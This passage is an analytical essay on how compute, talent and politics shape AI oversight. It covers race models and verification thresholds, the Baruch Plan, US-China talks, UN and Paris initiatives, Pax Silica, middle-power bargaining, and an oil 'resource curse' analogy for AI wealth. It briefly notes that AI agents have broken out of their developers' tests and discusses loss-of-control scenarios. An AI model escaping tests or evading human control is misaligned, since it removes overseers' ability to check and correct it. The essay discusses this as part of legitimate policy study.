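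Resources seem to affect how strict the rules are, through politics. France began to oppose binding duties once it had Mistral, and China softened its draft when it feared for its developers. Both cases still ended with a rule, but a milder one. The effect isn't uniform, since Italy resisted binding duties without a leading AI developer of its own, and California legislated despite having three. It also doesn't require much compute, since a promising start-up was enough in France.

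Growing capability should have pushed all five jurisdictions in the same direction at about the same time, but it did so only partly. South Korea and Japan passed their laws before the alarms of 2026. That year, the United States returned to testing and China extended its guidance to agents, but the EU postponed a large part of its Act. The postponement is a weak counterexample because it was already under way when Mythos Preview appeared in April, and the rules it affected were not aimed at frontier AI.

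Inspection is the feature that depends most visibly on talent, and many governments have begun hiring for it. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. If one of the other ten finds that a model is dangerous, it has to persuade someone else to act. Giving these bodies that power would require a change in their legal mandate but no additional chips.

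## Bargaining among states

Only the United States has switched off a frontier model worldwide, so other governments have to bargain if they want a say over such models outside their own borders. The United States has to bargain too, because Chinese companies can ignore its rules.

Resources such as compute and talent affect a negotiation by determining what each side gets if the talks fail. A government whose companies are ahead can walk away and stay ahead, so it will accept only a deal that leaves it better off than that. Domestic politics determines which deals a leader can sign without losing office. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam called this a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and with legislators, parties and interest groups at another, and needs a deal that both tables will accept.

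### A race between two states

Suppose states A and B both have companies close to building an AI system that would bring a decisive advantage. Each state chooses either speed or restraint. Restraint means making its companies show that one model is safe before they build the next. Being first is worth 100 to a state, being second is worth 40, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. Each state that chooses speed adds 10 percentage points to the chance of disaster. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one chooses speed, it has a 90 percent chance.

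Two restrained states can each expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70. If only A speeds, it can expect 0.9 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40) = 84.6, where the first 0.9 is the chance of avoiding disaster. The other results follow the same way, with A's listed first.

| | B restrains | B speeds |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 70, 70 | 41.4, 84.6 |
| A speeds | 84.6, 41.4 | 56, 56 |

A and B each do better by speeding, whatever the other does, so both speed and get 56, although both would prefer 70. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

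Greater danger can end the race without a treaty. If each speeding state adds *r* to the chance of disaster, speeding against a restrained rival is worth 94 × (1 − *r*), which falls below the 70 from restraint once *r* is above 25.5 percent. With these numbers, the threshold is the same against a rival that speeds. But each government acts on the danger it perceives. If A believes that *r* is 30 percent and B believes it is 10 percent, only A will hold back. A then has a strong reason to show B its evidence.

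A lead changes which state can be trusted to show restraint. Suppose A has a 90 percent chance of being first if both states make the same choice, is certain to be first if only A speeds, and has an even chance if only B speeds. If B restrains, A no longer gains by cheating, since it gets 90 by speeding and 94 by restraining. But if A restrains, B still gains by cheating, since it gets 63 by speeding and 46 by restraining. Because A cannot rely on B, both speed. If A's lead were so large that it would be first whatever happened, both would restrain, because speeding would only add danger.

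Verification can make a pact hold. Suppose the two states agree to restrain, and each will speed if it catches the other speeding. In the equal race, the expected payoff from cheating is 84.6 × (1 − q) + 56 × q, where q is the chance of getting caught. That is less than 70, the payoff from keeping the pact, once q is above 51 percent. When A leads, inspectors need to catch B about 65 percent of the time, because B would lose little if the pact collapsed. A could lower that to 50 percent by giving B a benefit worth 8 that stops if B is caught, and A would still do better than in a race.

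| Situation | Without a deal | Who gains by cheating | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal race, r = 10% | Both speed (56, 56) | Either | 51% |
| A well ahead, r = 10% | Both speed (75.2, 36.8) | Only B | 65% |
| A certain to be first, r = 10% | Both restrain (100, 40) | Neither | None |
| Equal race, r = 30% | Both restrain (70, 70) | Neither | None |

Domestic politics can still block a pact that would benefit both countries. If signing reduced the pact's value to A's leader by the equivalent of 20 points, perhaps because a faction saw restraint as surrender, the leader would value the pact at 50 and the race at 56. The leader would then choose the race even with perfect inspection.

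The game leaves out sabotage. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, describe a competition in which each state builds up its own chips, electricity, water and skilled workforce while trying to degrade its rival's. They give Iran's drone attacks on data centres as an example of such sabotage. A state that expects to lose a race may prefer sabotage to a pact.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at or associated with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the best-known model of such a race. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its system avoids disaster with probability s. A team values its own safe victory at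 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams.

If everyone knows everyone's skill and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses

s = Δ / e

or complete safety if that is more than 1. The runner-up could win only by cutting its own safety just below s − Δ, which would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The runner-up therefore holds back as long as s is no more than Δ / e, and the leader takes as much safety as that allows.

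With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 70 percent. It falls to 50 percent at e = 0.6, which corresponds to the two-state game's values of 100 for winning and 40 for second place, and to zero at e = 0.3. In both models, therefore, a bigger lead makes a race safer, and the risk depends heavily on how much each side minds losing. In the two-state game, raising the value of second place from 40 to 90 is enough for both states to choose restraint.

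Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that more information can raise the chance of disaster. When nobody knows any team's skill, including their own, n teams each choose s = μ / (n × e), again up to a maximum of 1. For two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. When both teams know each other's skill and their own, the average lead is one-third and the average chance of disaster rises to 67 percent. Adding more teams can also increase the danger.

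Whether information about rivals intensifies or calms an AI race may depend on the kind of information. In one model, teams learn how capable their rivals are but cannot make agreements. In another, a game between two states, inspectors find out whether a rival is keeping a promise. Publishing benchmark scores could therefore intensify a race that inspections of training and safety work would calm. Both models also assume that a single winner takes a decisive prize. If AI's benefits spread widely, governments have much less reason to race.

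### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic weapons, about nine of them. On June 14 its delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with uranium mines, and would inspect the rest. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

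Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. The commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not work without Soviet consent, and the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

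The American monopoly did not give the United States enough leverage to make the Soviet Union accept a deal. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme, so the Soviet Union could refuse and have its own bomb within a few years. Accepting meant opening a closed country to inspectors and remaining without a bomb, while the Americans kept theirs for the time being. Domestic politics also narrowed the American offer. In the summer of 1946 Congress forbade sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, and Baruch had added the clause on vetoes to an earlier, softer draft. Historians disagree about whether either government really wanted an agreement.

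The plan's failure is evidence against the claim that holding the resources is enough to obtain an international regime. The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came in 1968, when five states had them and both the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to stop others from getting them.

Some conditions for an agreement are worse for AI than they were for nuclear weapons in 1946. The best Chinese models are only about half a year behind the best American ones, and anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it, which is impossible with a bomb. Frontier AI also earns money, so restraint costs more. Companies own the models, and their interests may differ from their government's.

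Other conditions are better than those Baruch faced. AI agents have already broken out of their developers' tests, so even the leading state has a selfish reason for caution. The United States can also offer China advanced chips, which China will struggle to make for years. Baruch had no such inducement, since the Soviet Union could soon make what he was offering to control.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

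The United States has so far kept its most advanced chips out of negotiations with China over AI safety. In 2025 the two governments negotiated mainly about trade, and a truce that October paused new Chinese restrictions on rare earths and an expansion of the American export blacklist. AI risk became a regular subject in 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November.

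The September summit produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Trump said beforehand that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called advanced chips "the crown jewels of American technology" and said they were not part of the negotiations, as ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead* reports.

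Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then added the aim of exchanging methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). But VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported in mid-November that the incident channel was not yet working and that senior officials mostly contacted each other directly.

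After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans must take part in any decision to launch a major military operation. No written statement from the summit mentions this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in November 2024 that humans would control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent also said that the new understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

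These agreements require little of either side. A warning channel may stop an accident from turning into a military crisis, but it does not limit training or let anyone inspect it. Neither leader seems to think the danger justifies slowing down. Trump has called the technology "almost completely good", and Xi has asked for human control without offering to hold Chinese companies back. Both would be expected to choose speed under the logic of the two-state game. More alarming incidents could change that, even if each side's share of compute stayed the same.

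### The United Nations and the Paris Call

Washington has opposed a global oversight body throughout Trump's second term. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected centralised international control of AI at the Security Council in September 2025, and in 2026 Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Washington could not stop the UN from setting up bodies that only study and discuss AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. When the Assembly approved the panel's members the following February, only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

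The dialogue first met in July 2026. Of the countries that came, 111 had never taken part in any discussion of AI governance, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). At that year's General Assembly, 135 leaders raised AI, up from three in 2017 (Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026)). But because nearly every state has a voice in the dialogue, governments with little compute have most of the weight there, and the two main holders of compute don't need its permission.

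On September 21 the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a more ambitious proposal. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models pass certain levels of capability. The text creates no agency, defines no thresholds and binds nobody (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Leaders of 20 states and the European Commission signed at the launch, but neither the United States nor China did. By late November, 32 states had signed.

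Secretary-General António Guterres took up the idea at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on November 23. He asked governments to agree "within the next year" on a framework for managing AI risk, backed by "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The framework would include common approaches to testing and basic transparency requirements. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had described it as a structure that countries could use to build their own safety systems, not a treaty or a regulation (Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to complete the work.

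The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron hosted on November 9, brings companies into the bargaining among states. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), developers promise to be able to shut down models they control, even during training and internal use. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them considerable discretion. Governments and companies will explore whether they need a mechanism for sharing reports of serious incidents.

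The Dutch page lists nine governments, including Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Macron later counted 18 leaders of states and governments. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although Bessent joined the discussion. Of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, only Microsoft is on the Dutch list. OpenAI and Anthropic signed although their own government did not, which shows that other states can get promises directly from developers. But the two companies would have to obey American law if Washington ordered otherwise.

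### Pax Silica

The United States is building its own coalition. Pax Silica, the supply-chain pact it launched in December 2025, had more than 20 supporters by June 2026, when Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands joined, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). On November 15 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which commits them to cooperate in protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. China's foreign ministry objected to "closed, exclusive groupings".

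ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* (2026) argues that the pact makes political alignment a condition of access to chips, computing power and frontier models. Export controls only keep adversaries out, but a shared supply chain also gives Washington leverage over members that come to depend on it. The State Department instead describes the aim as reducing "coercive dependencies" on suppliers that might exploit them.

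The evidence that aligning with the United States helps a country get advanced chips is mixed. The United Arab Emirates joined the pact and got approval for such chips, which fits the argument. But Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on November 15, and the next day the new American chip rule required licences for shipments there. Washington evidently cared more about Chinese customers in Singapore than about rewarding a partner. The declaration, as reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), refers to mutually beneficial access to technology but guarantees no member any chips.

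Pax Silica could also affect how its members regulate AI. Its June declaration favoured growth over restrictions, and one of its proposed working groups covers "pro-innovation policy frameworks". If members dropped planned safety rules to keep their supply of chips, that would clearly show that control of chips can shape the institutions that oversee AI. There is little sign of that yet. South Korea, one of the first members, still brought its AI law into force in January 2026. At least five of the nine partners that signed in San Francisco have also signed the Norwegian-Finnish call or the Paris Call.

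### What middle powers can bargain with

A middle power is a state with an advanced economy or a large market but no leading frontier AI company. The Economist argues that a state-backed attempt to catch up would fail, because OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised well over $100 billion. The remaining options are to make dependence on foreign AI less dangerous or more mutual.

Market access is the most direct bargaining tool. Macron told the Bridgetown summit that agreeing to the Paris principles should be a condition for selling in a country. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants buyers to be able to cut off a model in an emergency, as "a condition of the sale". Such a cutoff would work only within the buyer's territory, so it would protect Barbados without limiting what a developer does elsewhere.

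A country with a small market cannot demand much alone. Suppose a safety duty would cost a developer five times what each country's market is worth to it. The developer would leave one country rather than accept the duty, but it would accept if six countries insisted together. It could then offer two of the six early access to its next model in return for dropping the demand. If they agreed, the remaining four markets would be worth less than the cost of complying, and the coalition would fail. Washington could split the coalition in the same way by offering chips.

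A few middle powers control a chokepoint in the chip supply chain. The Netherlands has ASML and its lithography machines, but it has mostly used this leverage alongside Washington, for example by keeping the most advanced machines from China. Using it against the United States would be risky, because ASML makes important parts of the machines in California. It would also be slow. Chip factories could keep using the machines they already have, so a refusal to sell new ones would take years to have its full effect, whereas the American order of June 2026 removed a model within hours. South Korea could act faster by withholding memory chips, since making AI chips requires a constant supply of them, but its companies would lose the sales.

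Most countries can build data centres, which The Economist values as insurance. It suggests that a country might offer sites in return for a promise of the same models Americans get. Slow grid connections are a common obstacle, and The Economist puts the average wait at two years in the United States, three in Britain or India, and three and a half in South Korea or Germany. Participants at Bridgetown proposed shared regional pools of chips for countries that cannot afford their own (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The chips would still come mainly from American designers, so a data centre protects a country much better against losing a model than against losing its next hardware shipment.

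Open-weight models make that insurance useful. If a frontier model is worth 10 to a country and an open-weight model it can run at home is worth 7, the country loses 3 instead of 10 by refusing a developer's terms, which makes its threat to refuse more credible. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a government that relies on future versions has partly replaced its dependence on the developer with dependence on China, although the copies it already has will keep working whatever Beijing decides.

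### Following Washington or bargaining together

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told The Economist that if America adopts rules for frontier models on its own, the rest of the world will accept them. There are good reasons to expect this. Most leading developers have to obey American law anyway, and a model that passes a thorough American test needs less testing in other countries. Few governments have the staff to run a rival system. South Korea voluntarily based its compute threshold partly on the American figure.

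Foreign governments cannot copy a framework that Washington will not publish. American tests also look for threats to the United States, and a model that is safe in English may be less safe in other languages. The UN's scientific panel wants countries to test for this problem themselves. Following American rules would not secure access to American models either. When the US government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models in June, Mythos stayed limited to approved American organisations, and allies had no say in that decision.

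The case for coalitions is that developers need foreign customers to justify their investment. The Economist points out that a large group of buyers gives developers a reason to lobby Washington against cutting those buyers off. Middle powers can therefore gain influence in American politics without owning a frontier company. So far, the coalitions have produced requests and promises, and no member has refused to buy a model because its developer rejected the coalition's terms.

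Other countries are therefore more likely to follow Washington on testing before release, where they have few alternatives, than on liability or emergency shutdowns at home, which they can settle with their own laws. The European Union may soon provide a test. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, expected the European Commission to sign the San Francisco Declaration in late November, according to UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration*. If the Commission joined and then enforced the AI Act leniently against American developers, that would suggest it had offered leniency in exchange for access to chips. If it fined one of them and European companies still got their chips, middle powers would have more room to bargain than Hassabis expects.

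## Whether AI wealth would free governments from their citizens

Governments have to bargain with their citizens, as well as with companies and other states, because they need people's taxes, work and votes, and soldiers and police who will obey orders. The strongest long-run form of the resource explanation is that advanced AI could end much of this dependence. On this view, parties and voters may influence oversight now, but the owners of compute would decide it later.

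The argument starts from oil. A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents, meaning income from owning something scarce, instead of from taxes on its people's work. As in Engerman and Sokoloff's account of sugar and slavery, what a country produces shapes who has a say in running it. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, apply the idea to AI. Their argument has five steps:

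1. AI does nearly all paid work better or more cheaply than people can, including physical work once robots improve.
2. The income that workers used to earn goes to the owners of models, chips, land and electricity.
3. Governments therefore get most of their revenue from taxing those owners.
4. Governments and companies look after people because people bring in money or can threaten their hold on power.
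5. Once people can do neither, governments and companies stop paying for schools, salaries and welfare, and nobody can make them start again.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country. Oil provides about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. If other revenue stayed the same, corporate tax receipts would have to be 3.3 times as large to match oil's share in Norway and 23 times as large to match its share in Saudi Arabia. AI companies pay only part of those corporate taxes, so rich countries are a long way from depending on AI for their revenue.

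Oil and AI could both lead a government to neglect its people, but AI could also make educating them unprofitable. Suppose a dollar spent on schooling adds four dollars to a pupil's lifetime earnings, and the government taxes earnings at 30 percent. It gets back $1.20, whether or not it also sells oil. Oil revenue makes the 20-cent gain less necessary, but schooling is still a good investment. If AI cut the increase in earnings to one dollar, the government would get back only 30 cents. AI is the greater threat in this respect, but only if it replaces most human work.

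*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that people keep governments and markets roughly in line with their wishes both deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and without trying, because both depend on their labour. According to the paper, AI could remove the influence people have through their labour and weaken the influence they have through voting and buying, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

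States depend on their citizens for labor as well as taxes. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats the people they come from risks a coup. Officials and judges use discretion in applying the law. If AI took over these jobs, elections could continue while citizens lost their other means of resisting. Kulveit and colleagues add that competition makes this replacement hard to stop, because a state that kept humans in these roles might fall behind one that did not.

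Drago and Laine mostly expect a small group of people to stay in charge. A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* objected that this expectation assumes AI can do every job but is still not dangerous. Kulveit and colleagues avoid the objection because they think the powerful could lose control too. Both arguments still depend on AI continuing to improve, an assumption that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds throughout the literature on gradual loss of control.

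### What automated research does to talent

AI research is an early test of whether AI can replace skilled people. The more of this research AI can do, the more leverage passes from employees, such as the 1,100 who signed the July 2026 letter, to the owners of compute.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has the newest figures. Between March and October, the estimated share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 percent for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Some of the increase may reflect a change in which tasks staff gave to agents. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users.

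OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 percent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its people. These answers allow a rough estimate of how much each input matters. Suppose research output is

Y = A × Hᵃ × C¹⁻ᵃ

where H is the number of people, C is compute, A is everything else and *a* is the weight of people. If losing 40 percent of the people is as bad as losing 30 percent of the compute, then 0.6ᵃ = 0.7¹⁻ᵃ, which gives *a* ≈ 0.41. The table compares this with a future in which automation has reduced *a* to 0.1.

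| | Output lost at *a* = 0.41 | Output lost at *a* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent of staff leave | 19% | 5% |
| 40 percent of compute is gone | 26% | 37% |

A walkout would then hardly hurt the company, while a government or cloud provider able to cut off its chips would have more power over it. The estimate relies on staff's guesses about their own work, and the formula treats all researchers as interchangeable.

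AI agents and human researchers are not interchangeable yet. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the same data, OpenAI's specialists still credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. By contrast, The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Anthropic said in June that humans made only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. The two companies may be counting different things, since a project involves many small choices of direction and few key ideas.

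An outside experiment supports the more cautious view. Researchers gave AI agents six days and a $3,000 budget to work on the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, then asked the papers' original authors to grade the results. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections. The agents read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments, but they could not tell which ideas deserved more work and stopped with more than half the money unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are no longer the newest.

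Automation will therefore probably weaken some researchers before others. Engineers who carry out well-defined tasks should lose leverage first. The few people who choose what to try could gain leverage for a while, because all other work would wait for their decisions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that compute could also become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease.

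Governments short of experts might also benefit. The EU's AI Office could use AI agents to inspect models with fewer staff, but it would need compute to run the agents and a capable model that the companies under inspection did not control.

### Does oil hinder democracy?

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) provides the best-known statistical evidence for a political resource curse, covering 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Ross scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and related the score to the country's fuel exports as a share of GDP five years earlier. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and the country's earlier democracy score. A country as dependent on oil as Angola or Kuwait, where fuel exports equalled about 45 percent of GDP, scored 1.5 points lower because of it.

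Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and farm exports did not. This fits the theory, since farming employs many people and brings governments little rent. Ross suggests three mechanisms. Governments with oil can buy off the public with low taxes and generous spending. They can also pay for larger security forces. Finally, their economies can grow without the education and specialised jobs that help people organise.

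The damage was much smaller in richer countries. In Ross's model, $10 billion a year of new oil exports lowers the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income per head is $800, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000. If AI revenue worked the same way, the countries with most of the frontier companies' income would be at less risk than a poor state.

But Ross's result disappears when each country is compared only with itself over time, according to a footnote in the article. That comparison matters because a lasting feature of a country could cause both dictatorship and dependence on oil. For example, a badly run state may fail to develop any other industry. To deal with this problem, Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, assembled data going back to 1800. They found that only eight of 53 countries that relied on resources tended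 to become less democratic as resource income rose. Nineteen tended to become more democratic, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. One of their two replies is that Haber and Menaldo's country studies had no control group. Oil states did become more democratic after the 1970s, but other states did so faster. After 1980, countries without much oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of those producing at least $100 of oil per person, and at five times the rate of those producing at least $500.

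Their other reply is that foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms on it. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. When Andersen and Ross allowed oil's effect to change around 1980, they found no strong evidence of a curse before that date and a clear one afterwards, even when comparing each country with itself over time.

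The effect is modest, however. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by between 1 and 4.7 points out of 100 over five years, depending on the year the change is assumed to begin. Oil explains only about 3 percent of the changes in democracy within oil-producing countries after 1984.

The dispute continues. Smith and Waldner (2021) stress in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the findings vary a good deal by region. According to Thad Dunning's work, as summarised in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic than their neighbours. The narrower claim that oil helps authoritarian governments last has held up best, and Ross (2013) reaches that conclusion in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, a review of the research. That finding does not mean that oil turns democracies into dictatorships, and Andersen and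 Ross cite studies that find no average effect on democracies.

The most important finding for AI is that the curse appeared when governments took the profits from companies. AI companies now keep most of what they earn, so today's governments are closer to the oil states of the 1950s than to those of the 1980s. Taxing or nationalising the companies is the obvious way to share their wealth, but it could also give a government the independent income that, according to the theory, makes it less dependent on its citizens.

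### What Norway had before the oil

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine quote the economist Steinar Holden, who points out that when Norway discovered oil it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption, working courts and a critical press. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most states became less democratic after discovering oil but those that were already fairly democratic did not. In a mathematical model described by Princeton's Andlinger Center, regions with more education and social trust before extraction starts are likewise much more likely to avoid the curse.

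This supports the political explanation, though one country cannot prove it. Norway was also fairly rich before the oil, and by Ross's estimates that wealth alone would have protected it from most of the damage. Its government still gets about 70 percent of its revenue from other sources, so it has continued to need people who work and pay tax. Norway is therefore evidence that good institutions can survive a large windfall, but it doesn't show what would happen to them if most people's work lost its value.

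Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a closer comparison. Both had oil and other resource rents of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and in each country a single autocrat had ruled since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that rulers share oil wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt. The difference between the two countries is therefore political, although Omanis gained clinics and not control over their government. Drago and Laine doubt that even this sharing would last, because AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolt hopeless.

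### Where AI differs from oil

Oil states can sell to foreigners and ignore what their own people can afford, but AI companies sell to businesses that ultimately depend mostly on household spending. Kulveit and colleagues estimate that consumer spending is about 70 percent of US GDP and labour income about 60 percent. If wages collapsed, many of the businesses that buy AI would lose their customers. Drago and Laine reply that governments, companies and very rich people could trade land, energy and machines with one another and leave everyone else out. That may be possible eventually, but in the meantime companies have a commercial reason to want people to have money.

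AI profits may also be less secure than oil profits. Oil producers earn rents because cheap oil is limited, whereas anyone with the hardware can copy and run an open-weight model. If competition keeps prices close to costs, most of the gains will go to users, and governments will have many taxpayers instead of a few. Chips, electricity and land would then be the scarce inputs, and their owners could still earn large rents.

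AI companies need permits, grid connections, and courts to enforce their contracts and protect their trade secrets. This gives governments power over them, but that power helps citizens only if they can influence the government. American residents have blocked data centres because they can vote and sue. People in an autocracy may have no more say over a data centre than over an oil field.

Location also matters for tax. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) distinguishes the servers, which a government can tax where they stand, from the intellectual property that earns most of the profit. A company can book that profit in another country. A tax on robots misses it, but a levy on AI services sold within the country can reach it wherever the servers are.

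The government of a country with neither AI companies nor such a levy would lose taxes on wages and get nothing in return. It would be poor and would still need its citizens, so the country would not become a rentier state. The oil comparison therefore fits the United States and China much better than it fits most other countries.

### Institutions that would have to come first

If the political explanation still holds in a world of automated work, countries with similar AI wealth should treat their citizens differently, according to the institutions they built beforehand. The timing matters because people can demand such institutions most effectively while governments still need their work. Free elections, independent courts and a free press are the obvious requirements, since Norway had all of them before it found oil. Several others follow from the ways in which AI could differ from oil:

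- *Taxes that reach AI profits.* *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) urges governments to tax the use of AI models before they lose the incentive to act. The paper overstates the oil evidence, since it says that most people in Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to square with the country's very low child mortality.
- *Payments or shares that belong to citizens by right.* If AI profits went straight to people, the government would have to tax them to get the money back, so it would still need their consent. A fund that ministers control would not have this effect.
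- *Limits on automating force.* Laws could require people to make certain decisions in the army, the police and the courts, so that someone could still refuse an order. In early 2026 Anthropic tried to set such limits through its contract with the Pentagon, which found another supplier.
- *Inspectors with their own compute.* If agents do the work of testing models, an oversight body that relies on a company's chips and credits cannot check that company independently.

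None of these would be easy to keep. A legislature can repeal a tax or raid a fund, and it would have more reason to do so once most voters no longer earned much. Constitutional protection would help, but only while judges and officials were willing to enforce it. Established democracies have mostly kept their institutions after finding oil, which offers some reassurance, but they all still needed their people to work.
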